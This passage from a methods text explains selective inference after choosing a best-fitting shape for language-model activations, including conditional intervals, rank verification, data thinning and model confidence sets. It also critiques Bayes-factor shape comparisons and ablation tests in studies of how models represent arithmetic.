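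In this example, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score would contain the true score only 84% of the time. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports simulations in which ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in under 1% of datasets with no signal, 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. With a strong signal, the same candidate wins nearly every time, so using the data to pick the winner has little effect on coverage.

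The winner's curse gets worse as the search widens. If 196 combinations of shape and layer are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score overstates the true value by about 2.7 standard errors on average. In practice the errors are correlated, because every shape is fitted to the same prompts. This reduces the excess, since an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect which shape wins. If every pair of shapes has errors with a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with seven shapes and a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.43 standard errors instead of 1.35.

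Researchers may want to know three different things about a winning shape, and each needs its own kind of answer:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How well does it fit? | an interval for its true score |
| Is it truly the best candidate? | a test against its rivals |
| Which shapes could still be the best? | a set of shapes |

*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for experiments with several treatments. Someone who only has to choose a treatment needs to know which is best, but someone who has to justify the choice also needs an accurate estimate of its effect. With shapes, if the circle and the discrete circle both fit very well, a researcher may know the selected shape's score precisely without knowing whether it is better than the other.

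### Conditioning on which shape won

In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) state the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They give an example of how selection distorts a test. Researchers measure many quantities but test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. With the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, 16% of the tests on quantities that are really zero give false positives, because the estimates closest to zero are never tested. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

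Conditional selective inference applies this principle by comparing the result only with datasets that would have led to the same question. Suppose a circle outscores a line by 2.2 standard errors of the difference. If the researcher had named the circle in advance, the one-sided p-value would be 0.014. But the researcher would have tested the line instead if the line had won. If the two shapes are equally good, the standardised difference D follows a standard normal distribution and each shape wins half the time. Given that the circle won, D must be positive, so the p-value is

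$$P(D \ge 2.2 \mid D > 0) = \frac{0.0139}{0.5} \approx 0.028.$$

This is the same as the ordinary two-sided p-value. A researcher who used one-sided tests at the 0.05 threshold instead would declare a winner in 10% of exact ties.

The approach extends to more complicated choices. In 2016, Lee and colleagues derived the conditional distribution for regression coefficients selected by the lasso, a method that keeps only some of the variables. Neufeld and colleagues describe this work as foundational. Conditioning on the circle having won is simpler, because it amounts to six inequalities, one for each rival. If the scores are jointly normal, the circle's lead over a rival then has a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with the impossible values cut off and the rest scaled up.

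Applications of selective inference to neural networks have mostly involved images. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) lists earlier tests for regions that a network marks as important, for the segments it divides an image into, and for attention maps in vision transformers. In each case, the region is tested on the same image the network used to pick it, much as a shape picked by its score might be tested on the same data.

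### An interval for the winner's score

The same reasoning gives an interval for how well the winner fits. Let y be its observed score, μ its true score, σ its standard error and l the score of the runner-up. The winner's score had to be above l, so if the errors are independent,

$$P(Y \ge y \mid Y > l) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((l-\mu)/\sigma\big)}.$$

The 95% interval contains every μ for which this probability is between 0.025 and 0.975. Its width depends heavily on the lead:

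| Lead over the runner-up, in standard errors | Interval relative to the observed score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −36.9 to +1.0 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 to +1.8 |
| 1.0 | −3.9 to +1.9 |
| 2.2 | −2.3 to +2.0 |
| 4.0 | −2.0 to +2.0 |

When the winning shape leads by four standard errors, the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. After a near tie, it is almost useless, because a narrow win does little to rule out a low true score. A shape with a very low true score would hardly ever win, but when it did, it would win narrowly. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected width of such intervals is infinite. For the circle's lead of 0.057 and a standard error of 0.09, the conditional interval runs from 1.73 to 2.44, while the ordinary interval runs from 2.09 to 2.44.

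Simultaneous intervals remain valid after the best shape has been picked because they cover all the shapes at once. Berk and colleagues developed this approach in 2013 for regressions in which the data choose the variables. With seven shapes, a Bonferroni correction widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.69 standard errors. All seven intervals then contain their true scores at least 95% of the time, so it doesn't matter how the researcher picks one.

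The coverage guarantee for corrected intervals is an average over all the shapes that might have won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0. The corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won. They describe picking the wrong candidate and then missing its true value as being wrong twice. They prefer conditional intervals for that reason, though they accept that the conditional guarantee is sometimes so strict that an average one is more realistic.

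Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey combined the two approaches in *Inference on Winners*. Their hybrid method starts with a wide simultaneous interval, say at 99.5%, and conditions on both the selection and the true score lying inside that interval. With seven shapes, the lower limit is then at most 3.4 standard errors below the observed score, even after a near tie.

Another solution is to add random noise to the scores before picking the winner. The choice then depends less on the exact scores, which leaves more information for the interval. Neufeld and colleagues report that a very small amount of noise can shorten the intervals drastically. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, developed a method of this type for winners such as top-ranked models on leaderboards and the most predictive features in a model. They report that it gives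 shorter intervals than existing methods and picks nearly the same winners as an ordinary ranking.

### Testing whether the winner is the best

*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves that an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is often enough to verify that the winner is best, however many candidates there are. A test of whether the circle is the best of seven shapes therefore often needs no correction for the other six.

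They illustrate this with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 caucus. Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151, with ten other options behind them. If Trump and Cruz were tied, each of their 490 combined votes would be equally likely to go to either. The two-sided p-value is 0.006, so they conclude that Trump led everyone else in the population polled. The same test then compares Cruz with Rubio, and so on down the list until a difference is not significant. This procedure confirmed the first four places.

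The proof compares the winner with each rival separately, conditional on the winner having won, and gets a p-value for each comparison. To claim that the winner is best, a researcher has to reject, for every rival, the hypothesis that the rival is at least as good, so even the largest p-value must be below the significance level. Under Hung and Fithian's conditions, the largest is always the runner-up's. Conditioning doubles the runner-up's one-sided p-value, as in the example with two shapes, and no other adjustment is needed.

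One of the conditions is that the candidates' errors are interchangeable. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example where they aren't. Of five candidates, four have similar true values and very precise scores, and the fifth is slightly better but has a very noisy score. When the noisy score comes out low, the test between the winner and the runner-up can give p = 2 × 10⁻⁹, even though the winner isn't the best. Comparing the winner with the noisy candidate instead gives p = 0.42. The false positive rate of the test between the winner and the runner-up in this example is at least 34.4% at the 0.05 threshold.

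Correlated errors cause the same trouble because they make some differences much noisier than others. Two circles fitted to the same prompts will tend to have good and bad luck together, while a circle and a semicircle will do so less. Take the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a standard error of 0.09 for each shape, and invented correlations:

| Rival | Circle's lead | Correlation with the circle's error | Standard error of the lead | Two-sided p-value |
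|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete circular | 0.057 | 0.975 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Semicircular | 0.122 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.13 |
| Linear | 0.414 | 0.40 | 0.099 | below 0.001 |

The circle clearly beats the runner-up, the discrete circle, but not the semicircle in third place. A researcher who compared the circle only with the runner-up would wrongly conclude that it is clearly the best shape.

Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, solved this problem for normally distributed scores with any known covariance. The researcher divides the winner's lead over each rival by the standard error of that lead, then runs an ordinary two-sided test on the smallest ratio. Here the smallest ratio is for the lead over the semicircle, which gives p = 0.13. The cutoff stays at 1.96 standard errors for any number of candidates, whereas Tukey's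 standard test for comparing all pairs requires 2.95 with seven independent shapes. Sood also gives a more complicated version that can be more powerful. In a simulation designed to show the difference, it confirmed the right winner every time, while the simple version did so less than 6% of the time.

One of Sood's motivating examples is Chatbot Arena, which ranked 206 language models from users' votes. Sood also mentions machine learning models scored on a shared dataset, which is very similar to comparing shapes on shared prompts. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the covariance from the data. They can do this with a bootstrap, by scoring every shape on the same resamples and measuring how the scores vary together. This covers variation between prompts but not between language models.

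### Splitting, thinning and fission

Testing the winning shape on held-out data also avoids the winner's curse. But splitting 500 prompts into 250 for picking the shape and 250 for testing it leaves less data for each step. Fithian and colleagues proposed data carving to recover some of the loss. Carving also uses 250 prompts to pick the shape, but it then tests that shape on all 500, conditional on the first 250 having led to that choice. It is more powerful than splitting, but Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it is not readily available.

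Sometimes there is nothing to split. A researcher may have only one published score per shape, for example. Data thinning splits the number itself. Suppose a score Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and known variance σ². For a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draw random noise ζ and compute

$$\zeta \sim N\big(0,\ \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2\big), \qquad Y_{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{inf}} = Y - Y_{\text{sel}}.$$

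The two parts are independent, although they add up to the original score. The first has mean εμ and contains a fraction ε of the information about μ, and the second contains the rest. The researcher picks the best shape using the first parts and evaluates it using the second.

The circle's score is 2.268, with a standard error of 0.09. With ε = 0.5, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.045. If the noise drawn is 0.020, the first part is 1.134 + 0.020 = 1.154 and the second is 2.268 − 1.154 = 1.114. Doubling the second part gives an estimate of 2.228 for the circle's true score, with a standard error of 0.127. If the circle has the highest first part among the seven shapes, this estimate is free of the winner's curse.

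Data fission, a related method, draws Z with the same variance as Y, then uses Y + τZ for selection and Y − Z/τ for inference. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) shows that for a normal distribution with known variance, thinning and fission are the same apart from scaling, with ε = 1/(1 + τ²). Fission in general also allows the two parts to depend on each other, which makes inference harder, but it can handle data that thinning cannot, such as a yes-or-no record of whether the model answered correctly.

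Both Gaussian formulas need the right variance. If the researcher thinks the standard error is 0.06 when it is really 0.09, the added noise is too weak and the two halves have a correlation of 0.38. Part of the luck that made the circle win then carries over into its evaluation. If there are several correlated scores, the noise must be generated from their full covariance matrix. Thinning is most attractive when there are only one or a few observations, as *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2024) points out, but the covariance is also hardest to estimate in that case.

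The size of the covariance matrix depends on whether the researcher thins the scores or the activations. For seven scores, the matrix has 28 distinct entries, which a bootstrap can estimate if the prompts are available. For the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have 3,072 dimensions, it has about 4.7 million. A researcher with enough prompts to estimate all of those could simply split the prompts instead of thinning.

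### Clusters found in the same activations

Sample splitting doesn't correct for selection when a clustering algorithm creates the groups and the researcher then tests whether those groups differ.

Suppose one coordinate of 100 activations is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm splits the activations at the median of that coordinate, so the upper 50 average about 0.8 and the lower 50 about −0.8. The difference is about 1.6, and its usual standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The two halves therefore seem to differ by about eight standard errors, even though all 100 values come from the same distribution.

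Fresh data doesn't help, because if the researcher splits another 100 activations at the same cutoff, the difference is again about eight standard errors. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed the same failure in simulated noise. They clustered one half of each dataset, then assigned each point in the other half to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours. The usual test still produced far too many false positives, because the values being tested had also determined the groups.

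One way to test whether two clusters' true means differ is to condition on the clusters the algorithm found. This requires finding the distances at which the algorithm would still produce the same clusters if the two were pushed together or pulled apart. In one example, the clusters are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds them at any distance of at least 2.8. The p-value is then the probability, if the true means are equal, that the distance is at least 4 given that it is at least 2.8. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means.

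The original test assumes independent noise with the same known variance in every dimension, which is unrealistic for activations. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating the covariance involves a trade-off between controlling false positives and detecting real differences.

A significant difference between cluster means is not evidence for separate clusters over a continuous shape. If months lie on a ring, a clustering algorithm will cut the ring into arcs whose true means differ, so a valid test should reject equality. Shuffling the month labels can show whether the clusters are related to the calendar. That test is valid even on the prompts used for clustering, as long as the labels played no part in the clustering or in choosing the number of clusters.

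### The model confidence set

When no shape is clearly the best, a list of the remaining possibilities is more informative than a failed test. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a procedure that returns a set containing the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works like this:

1. Start with all the shapes.
2. Test whether all the remaining shapes are equally good.
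3. If the test rejects, remove the shape that does worst relative to another remaining shape, measured in standard errors, and return to step 2.
4. If it doesn't reject, stop and report the shapes that are left.

A bootstrap can provide the p-values, because it preserves the correlations between scores. With the leads and correlations from the rank verification example, and invented numbers for the rest, the procedure might run as follows:

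| Round | Shapes left | Worst shape | Its shortfall, in standard errors | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Cluster | 14.0 | below 0.001 | removed |
| 2 | 6 | Log-linear | 9.2 | below 0.001 | removed |
| 3 | 5 | Linear | 4.2 | below 0.001 | removed |
| 4 | 4 | Log-semicircular | 3.5 | 0.003 | removed |
| 5 | 3 | Discrete circular | 2.8 | 0.013 | removed |
| 6 | 2 | Semicircular | 1.5 | 0.13 | stop |

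The set contains the circle and the semicircle. It leaves out the discrete circle, which scored higher than the semicircle, because the discrete circle is slightly but consistently worse than the circle. However, its shortfall of 0.057 is well below the example plan's threshold of 0.2 for an important difference. A researcher should therefore report the differences along with the set, or readers may think the discrete circle fits badly.

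Hansen and colleagues compare the set to a confidence interval, since it keeps more models when the data are less informative. On the date task with only two labels, a sensible version would keep all six tied shapes instead of naming a log-semicircle the winner. The procedure doesn't assume that any candidate is true, so a set with one shape means only that this shape beat the others on the list. The 95% confidence level describes the procedure as a whole, not the probability that the circle is right.

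The software that Bernardi and Catania present in *The Model Confidence Set package for R* accepts any measure of loss, so it could in principle use stress. The user still has to supply suitable observations, and five hundred resamples of the same prompts would be no more independent here than in a rank test.

### Testing each shape as a possible best

More recent methods build the confidence set by testing whether each shape could be the best and keeping every shape the test doesn't reject. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) describes this as inverting a test. It calls the general problem discrete argmin inference, because the best model is the one with the smallest expected loss.

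In a simple version, a researcher tests whether the line could be best by using half the prompts to find its strongest rival, perhaps the circle, and the other half to run a one-sided test of whether that rival is better. The researcher does this for all seven shapes at the 0.05 threshold and keeps the set of shapes that are not rejected. The seven tests need no correction because the set misses the best shape only if the test of that shape wrongly rejects it, which happens at most 5% of the time. If several shapes tie for best, each has at least a 95% chance of being in the set.

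Lei proposed a related method for cross-validated scores in 2020. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) covers it and a later study by Kissel and Lei, which found an advantage in testing differences between models instead of making a separate interval for each. For example, the separate intervals for the circle and the discrete circle, 2.268 ± 0.18 and 2.211 ± 0.18, overlap heavily. But their scores have a correlation of 0.975, so the interval for their difference is 0.057 ± 0.039, which excludes zero. Lei also suggests picking the simplest model in the set, which would be the line if a line and a helix both remained for numbers.

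Zhang, Lee and Lei developed a version in 2024 that compares each candidate with a weighted average of its rivals. The strongest rivals get the most weight, and the weights for each observation come from other observations. The method allows ties, but *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that one of its assumptions may fail when candidates are highly correlated, as the two circles probably are.

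These methods assume that the loss is an average over independent observations, but stress is a ratio computed over pairs of prompts. One workaround is to fit the maps on some prompts, split 500 new prompts into 25 batches of 20, and compute the stress of every shape in each batch. The 25 sets of scores are independent as long as the prompts are, although each score is noisier than one computed from all 500 prompts.

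### Choosing a method

For most comparisons of shapes, a fresh sample of prompts is the best option. A researcher who has already picked the circle can use ordinary intervals and one-sided tests on it. Claiming that the circle is the best shape requires it to beat each of its six rivals at the 0.05 threshold, but no correction, because the claim fails if even one comparison fails. The other methods are useful when fresh data is unavailable:

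| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The prompts are fixed and the highest score decides | Sood's test, and a conditional interval if the lead is large |
| The same, but the top shapes are nearly tied | a hybrid or simultaneous interval, and a confidence set |
| The researcher picks by eye from a complete list | simultaneous intervals |
| There is one score per shape, with a known covariance | thinning |
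| An algorithm found the groups | a selective test for clusters |

New prompts and thinning do not change the number of weekdays, which is fixed at seven, or add independent families of language models. Three families are too few to estimate the covariance of seven scores across families, so reporting each family's scores separately is more informative.

Conditional methods also require a selection rule that can be written down, such as "choose the shape with the highest score". Rotating plots until one looks like a ring doesn't qualify, and Neufeld and colleagues consider such informal, unrecorded exploration an unlikely candidate for conditional inference. Sample splitting allows it only if the researcher explored just one part of the data, and simultaneous intervals allow it only if the researcher listed every option beforehand. Once a researcher has explored all the data without such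 a list, no calculation on the same data can account for the choice.

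## Comparing shapes by marginal likelihood and testing whether the model uses them

A flexible shape, such as a helix, has an advantage over a line when both are fitted to the same prompts. Held-out scoring offsets this advantage by testing the shapes on new prompts, while marginal likelihood uses the original prompts and penalizes each shape for its flexibility.

### Fit minus flexibility

The marginal likelihood of a shape is the probability of the observed activations, averaged over all the sizes and orientations that the prior allows. A flexible shape could have produced many different datasets, so it gives each a lower probability. The ratio of two shapes' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, in units called nats. A difference of 5 nats is a Bayes factor of about 150, which gives the favored shape a probability of 99.3% if the two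 shapes were equally plausible beforehand.

This average has an exact formula if the activations are a linear function of the shape's features plus Gaussian noise, which is the version Kumar and colleagues use. Let z_j hold coordinate j of all N activations, Φ the features (such as the sine and cosine of each label), α the prior variance of their weights, and D the noise variances. With r coordinates,

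$$\log p(z_1,\dots,z_r \mid \text{shape}) = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\log \mathcal N\big(z_j;\ 0,\ \alpha\Phi\Phi^\top + D\big).$$

Suppose the labels are the numbers 0 to 99, and a researcher compares a line with a helix that adds a wave of period 10. Take a single coordinate with a noise variance of 1, and ignore the slight overlap between the wave and the line. If the fitted wave has amplitude A, adding it changes the log marginal likelihood by

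$$\frac{NA^2}{4}\cdot\frac{\alpha N/2}{1+\alpha N/2}\;-\;\log\!\big(1+\alpha N/2\big).$$

The first term is the improvement in fit and the second is the penalty. For an amplitude of 0.3 and α = 1:

| Prompts | Fit | Penalty | Helix's lead in nats | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 3.3 | −2.2 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 290 |
| 5,000 | 112.5 | 7.8 | 104.6 | about 10⁴⁵ |

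With 50 prompts, the wave improves the fit too little to offset the penalty for its two extra weights. The fit term grows in proportion to the number of prompts, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so with enough prompts the model with the wave has the higher marginal likelihood even if the wave is tiny. *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification* (2019) derives the same two rates for models of survival times, and they hold even when the models are wrong.

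### What a large Bayes factor can hide

The prior affects the result even with plenty of data. With 500 prompts, the helix leads by 7.6 nats if α is 0.1 and by 1.1 if α is 100. If α is 1,000, it trails by 1.2, because such a wide prior puts most of its probability on waves far larger than the one in the data. Yet the fitted wave and its predictions for new prompts are practically the same in all three cases. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) makes the general point that marginal likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under the prior, which can be a poor guide to how well the fitted model will predict new data.

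An error in the noise model can matter even more. If the researcher assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value is 1, the helix's lead with 500 prompts rises from 5.7 to 38 nats.

Dependent observations have a similar effect. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 50 prompts, each copied ten times. The correct answer is then −2.2 nats, in favour of the line, but the formula still gives 5.7 in favour of the helix. Many researchers generate hundreds of prompts from one template, and those prompts may share deviations that the formula treats as independent.

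A Bayes factor can also be huge when both candidates are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the example of a coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, the hypotheses are equally bad, but each toss moves the log Bayes factor up or down by 1.39 nats, so it drifts further from zero. One hypothesis leads by more than 5 nats 76% of the time after 100 tosses, and 98% of the time after 10,000.

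*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports that the probability often concentrates entirely on one model, and that a moderate change in the data can move it to another. Comparisons of shapes are open to this problem because no named shape is likely to describe activations exactly. A researcher can check for it by repeating the comparison on resampled prompts and seeing whether the same shape wins.

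### Four claims about 4,860 cells

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar and colleagues apply marginal likelihood to arithmetic. They asked three models (Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B) to add and multiply numbers from 0 to 99, and read the activations at the final "=" of the prompt. They defined 108 concepts, such as the first operand, the units digit of the answer and the carry. Combining the three models, five layers, 108 concepts and three ways of preprocessing the activations gives 4,860 cells. They kept only problems that the model answered correctly, which left between 2,751 and 9,963 for each model and task.

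They argue that researchers often treat an accurate probe, meaning a simple linear readout of a concept, as evidence for four separate claims. Their study tests each claim on the same cells:

| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Decodability: a linear readout can recover the concept | The average activations for the concept's values differ more than in 99% of 1,000 label shuffles |
| Shape: the activations form a particular shape | A named shape beats a generic smooth curve by at least 5 nats |
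| Ownership: the shape belongs to this concept | The shape's lead grows when the directions of related concepts are removed |
| Causal use: the output depends on the shape | Deleting the shape's directions changes the score of the right answer by at least 0.5 more than deleting random directions |

Decodability was a weak requirement. Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells met it, but the directions of most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would explain. Such overlap is unsurprising in arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading the product of the units digits.

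For the shape test, the generic smooth curve is a cubic polynomial in the concept's value, with no repeating part. The threshold is 5 nats, or 10 nats for concepts with six or fewer values. The test returns no shape if no candidate exceeds the threshold, or if the correlation between the fitted positions and the concept's values is below 0.5.

For the strictest grade, the winner must also stay first under nine combinations of random seeds and prior variances, and its held-out error can be at most 10% above that of the best alternative. Its lead over the runner-up must meet the same threshold after a correction for uncertainty about the period. Kumar and colleagues also compared each result with 10,000 permutations of the concept's values and controlled the false discovery rate at 10%. They call the 338 comparisons that met all these conditions "strongly supported".

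In the held-out condition, only the shape's weights come from the training folds. The subspace, the candidate periods, the noise variances and the prior variance all come from the full set of problems, including those used for scoring. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the check therefore does not test the whole analysis on unseen problems. Because they also chose the prior variance that maximised the marginal likelihood of the best shape, they repeated the comparison at three fixed values.

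### Why ribbons and tori won

All 338 strongly supported comparisons selected a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. The next table covers all 1,457 cells in which Kumar and colleagues fitted shapes. Its last column shows how much of the variance between ten digits each shape could explain if the digits formed ten unrelated groups, all equally far apart:

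| Candidate | Features | Cells where it ranked first | Share explained for ten unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Circle | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| Open helix | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Concentric (a circle with a fixed drift in radius) | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| Cubic baseline | 3 | 13 | 33% |
| Torus | 4 | 230 | 44% |
| Ribbon | 5 | 1,208 | 56% |

The two shapes with the most features won 99% of the cells. They may be the correct shapes, but the last column shows that they would also win if the digits had no order. Ten unrelated groups occupy nine dimensions, and each extra feature captures one more dimension. If the variance between groups in each dimension equals the noise variance, a ribbon would beat the cubic by more than 8,000 nats on GPT-J's 8,415 correct addition problems. For comparison, the median lead for strongly supported comparisons on the study's main concepts was 10,866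 nats.

The requirement that positions correlate with values could reject some of these fits, but it does not test for order, because a linear map can arrange separate groups in any order. The permutations would reveal the problem only if all problems with the same value received the same new value, instead of values being shuffled across individual problems. Which kind was used is unclear from the description of the control. A baseline with five features, such as a fifth-degree polynomial, would also make the comparison fairer.

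These leads are large partly because there are many problems. The noise model treats each problem as an independent observation around the curve and does not allow a digit's average to lie slightly off it. If 840 problems share a digit and their average is 0.2 noise standard deviations from the curve in one coordinate, a shape that can bend to pass through that average gains 840 × 0.2²/2, or about 17 nats, from that offset alone. Kumar and colleagues note that the lead depends on the number of problems and coordinates, and that clearing the 5-nat threshold is necessary but rarely decides the outcome. Adding a second noise term for each digit would bring the leads closer to what ten digits can support.

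Kantamneni and Tegmark found a generalised helix in the same three models. Their helix has four periods, whereas the open helix on the newer list has only one, so the open helix's defeat is little evidence against theirs. The torus, which has two periods and no line, is part of their helix, and Kumar and colleagues accordingly describe their ribbons and tori as a refinement of it. But they did not include the generalised helix in their comparison, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten the ribbon.

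A simple example shows how much the list matters. Suppose the activations for numbers contain a line with variance 1.2, a circle of period 10 with variance 1.0, a circle of period 5 with variance 0.6 and an even–odd alternation with variance 0.2. There are 500 prompts, the noise variance is 1, and the overlap between components is negligible:

| Candidates | Winner | Variance explained | Lead over the runner-up, before penalties |
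|---|---|---|---|
| Line and circle | Line | 1.2 of 3.0 | 50 nats |
| Add a torus | Torus | 1.6 of 3.0 | 100 nats |
| Add an open helix | Open helix | 2.2 of 3.0 | 150 nats |
| Add a helix with periods 2, 5 and 10 | That helix | 3.0 of 3.0 | 200 nats |

The penalty is only about 3 nats per extra feature and coordinate, so every winner in this table wins overwhelmingly, but only the last is correct. A Bayes factor only compares the candidates with each other, so it can be enormous even when all of them are poor.

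The token position at which activations are read may also matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted operands at the operands' own tokens, whereas the newer study used activations from the "=" token throughout. By that point the activations have begun to shift towards representing the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this shift could produce the ribbon's extra features, but they did not test it.

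### Whether a shape belongs to its concept

To test ownership, Kumar and colleagues listed the related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts before running any experiment. For each cell, they removed the related concepts' directions from the activations and refitted the selected shape and the cubic baseline. They called a shape "owned" if its lead over the baseline grew, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned and 1,077 (81%) inherited.

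The word "inherited" covers some very different outcomes, as these invented leads show:

| Lead before removal | Lead after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nats | 12,000 nats | owned |
| 10,000 nats | 10,000 nats | inherited |
| 10,000 nats | 9,000 nats | inherited |
| 10,000 nats | 2 nats | inherited |

In the second row, the related concepts have nothing to do with the shape. In the third, the shape is almost unchanged and would still be selected. The 81% therefore does not mean that four in five shapes disappear when their related concepts are removed. "Owned" is the hardest verdict to reach, because a shape's lead can grow only if the removed part of the activations had been reducing it, as when a related concept contributes a smooth trend that the cubic fits well.

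The clearest owned shape is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the directions of both digits eliminated 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. So the network seems to encode this sum in a way that the separate digits do not explain.

For some concepts, the arithmetic practically guarantees a verdict of "inherited". The units digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the operands' units digits. All problems with 3 × 7 in the units column end in 1, so if the network built a separate circle for the last digit, their average activation would include the point for 1 on that circle. Removing the directions for the product of the units digits would then remove the circle too. The units digit of the product was judged "inherited" in all 30 of its cells, and none of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries was judged "owned".

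Kumar and colleagues recognise this risk of wrongly judging a shape to be inherited. They also warn that a shape can look owned only because the list omits the concept it came from. An ownership verdict therefore depends on which concepts the list includes.

### Deleting and replacing directions

Everything so far describes activations that the researcher leaves alone. An intervention changes them and measures what happens to the output, which provides a different kind of evidence. Let h be an activation, h̄ the average activation and h̃ the activation from another problem, called the donor. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a subspace, the two standard interventions are

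$$\text{ablation: } h - PP^\top(h-\bar h), \qquad \text{patching: } h + PP^\top(\tilde h - h).$$

Ablation removes the information in the subspace that distinguishes this problem from others. Patching replaces that information with the donor problem's, so we can also predict how the output should change. For example, if the subspace holds the answer's last digit and the donor's answer ends in 4, the model's output should shift towards the donor's answer.

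Kumar and colleagues applied both to the whole probe subspace, which had a median of nine dimensions, and to the directions within it that the selected shape occupies, at most five. These are the average changes in accuracy from ablation, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Ablating the probe subspace | Ablating the shape's directions | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | −21.5 | −15.0 | 70% |
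| GPT-J, multiplication | −11.2 | −7.6 | 68% |
| Llama, addition | −6.3 | −2.0 | 32% |
| Llama, multiplication | −4.0 | −2.2 | 55% |
| Pythia, addition | −15.5 | −6.7 | 43% |
| Pythia, multiplication | −20.0 | −13.8 | 69% |
| All 1,330 cells | −12.6 | −7.7 | 61% |

It is hard to say whether 61% is a lot, because any five of nine directions would keep 56% of the effect if it were spread evenly over them. The study did not test five random directions inside each probe subspace, which would be the right comparison.

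Kumar and colleagues compared each ablation with ablations of five random subspaces of equal rank, drawn from all 4,096 dimensions. This shows that the effect does not come just from disturbing a few dimensions. But five random directions contain only about 0.1% of an activation's variance on average, so ablating them barely changes anything. The researchers acknowledge that this control matches the intervention's rank but not its variance, and that it cannot rule out a dormant pathway, one that affects the output only when someone intervenes on it.

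Shapes passed the causal test about equally often whether they were owned (41%) or inherited (42%). Of the 1,330 cells, 46 passed all four tests. If the grades for shape, ownership and causal use were unrelated, we would expect about 33 to pass, so the total is small mostly because cells must meet three fairly strict requirements. The 46 cells also overlap. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and only five combinations pass under all three kinds of preprocessing. Because of this overlap, Kumar and colleagues don't test their counts for significance. They consider 46 a conservative figure.

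### Patching in a fitted shape

Ablating a shape's directions removes all the information in them, however it is arranged. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a more specific test. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first operand, then replaced that operand's activation with the position that a fitted curve predicts for the right one. If the curve captures what the network needs, the score of the right answer should recover. These are the improvements at each curve's best layer, in logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities:

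| Problem | Generalised helix | Polynomial | Circles only | Nine principal components | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 3.09 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 7.86 |

The polynomial is a good control because it has as many terms as the helix. It recovers less than half as much as the helix for addition, so the repeating waves matter. The line matters much less, since the circles do nearly as well without it. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, and fitting and testing on separate numbers made no meaningful difference.

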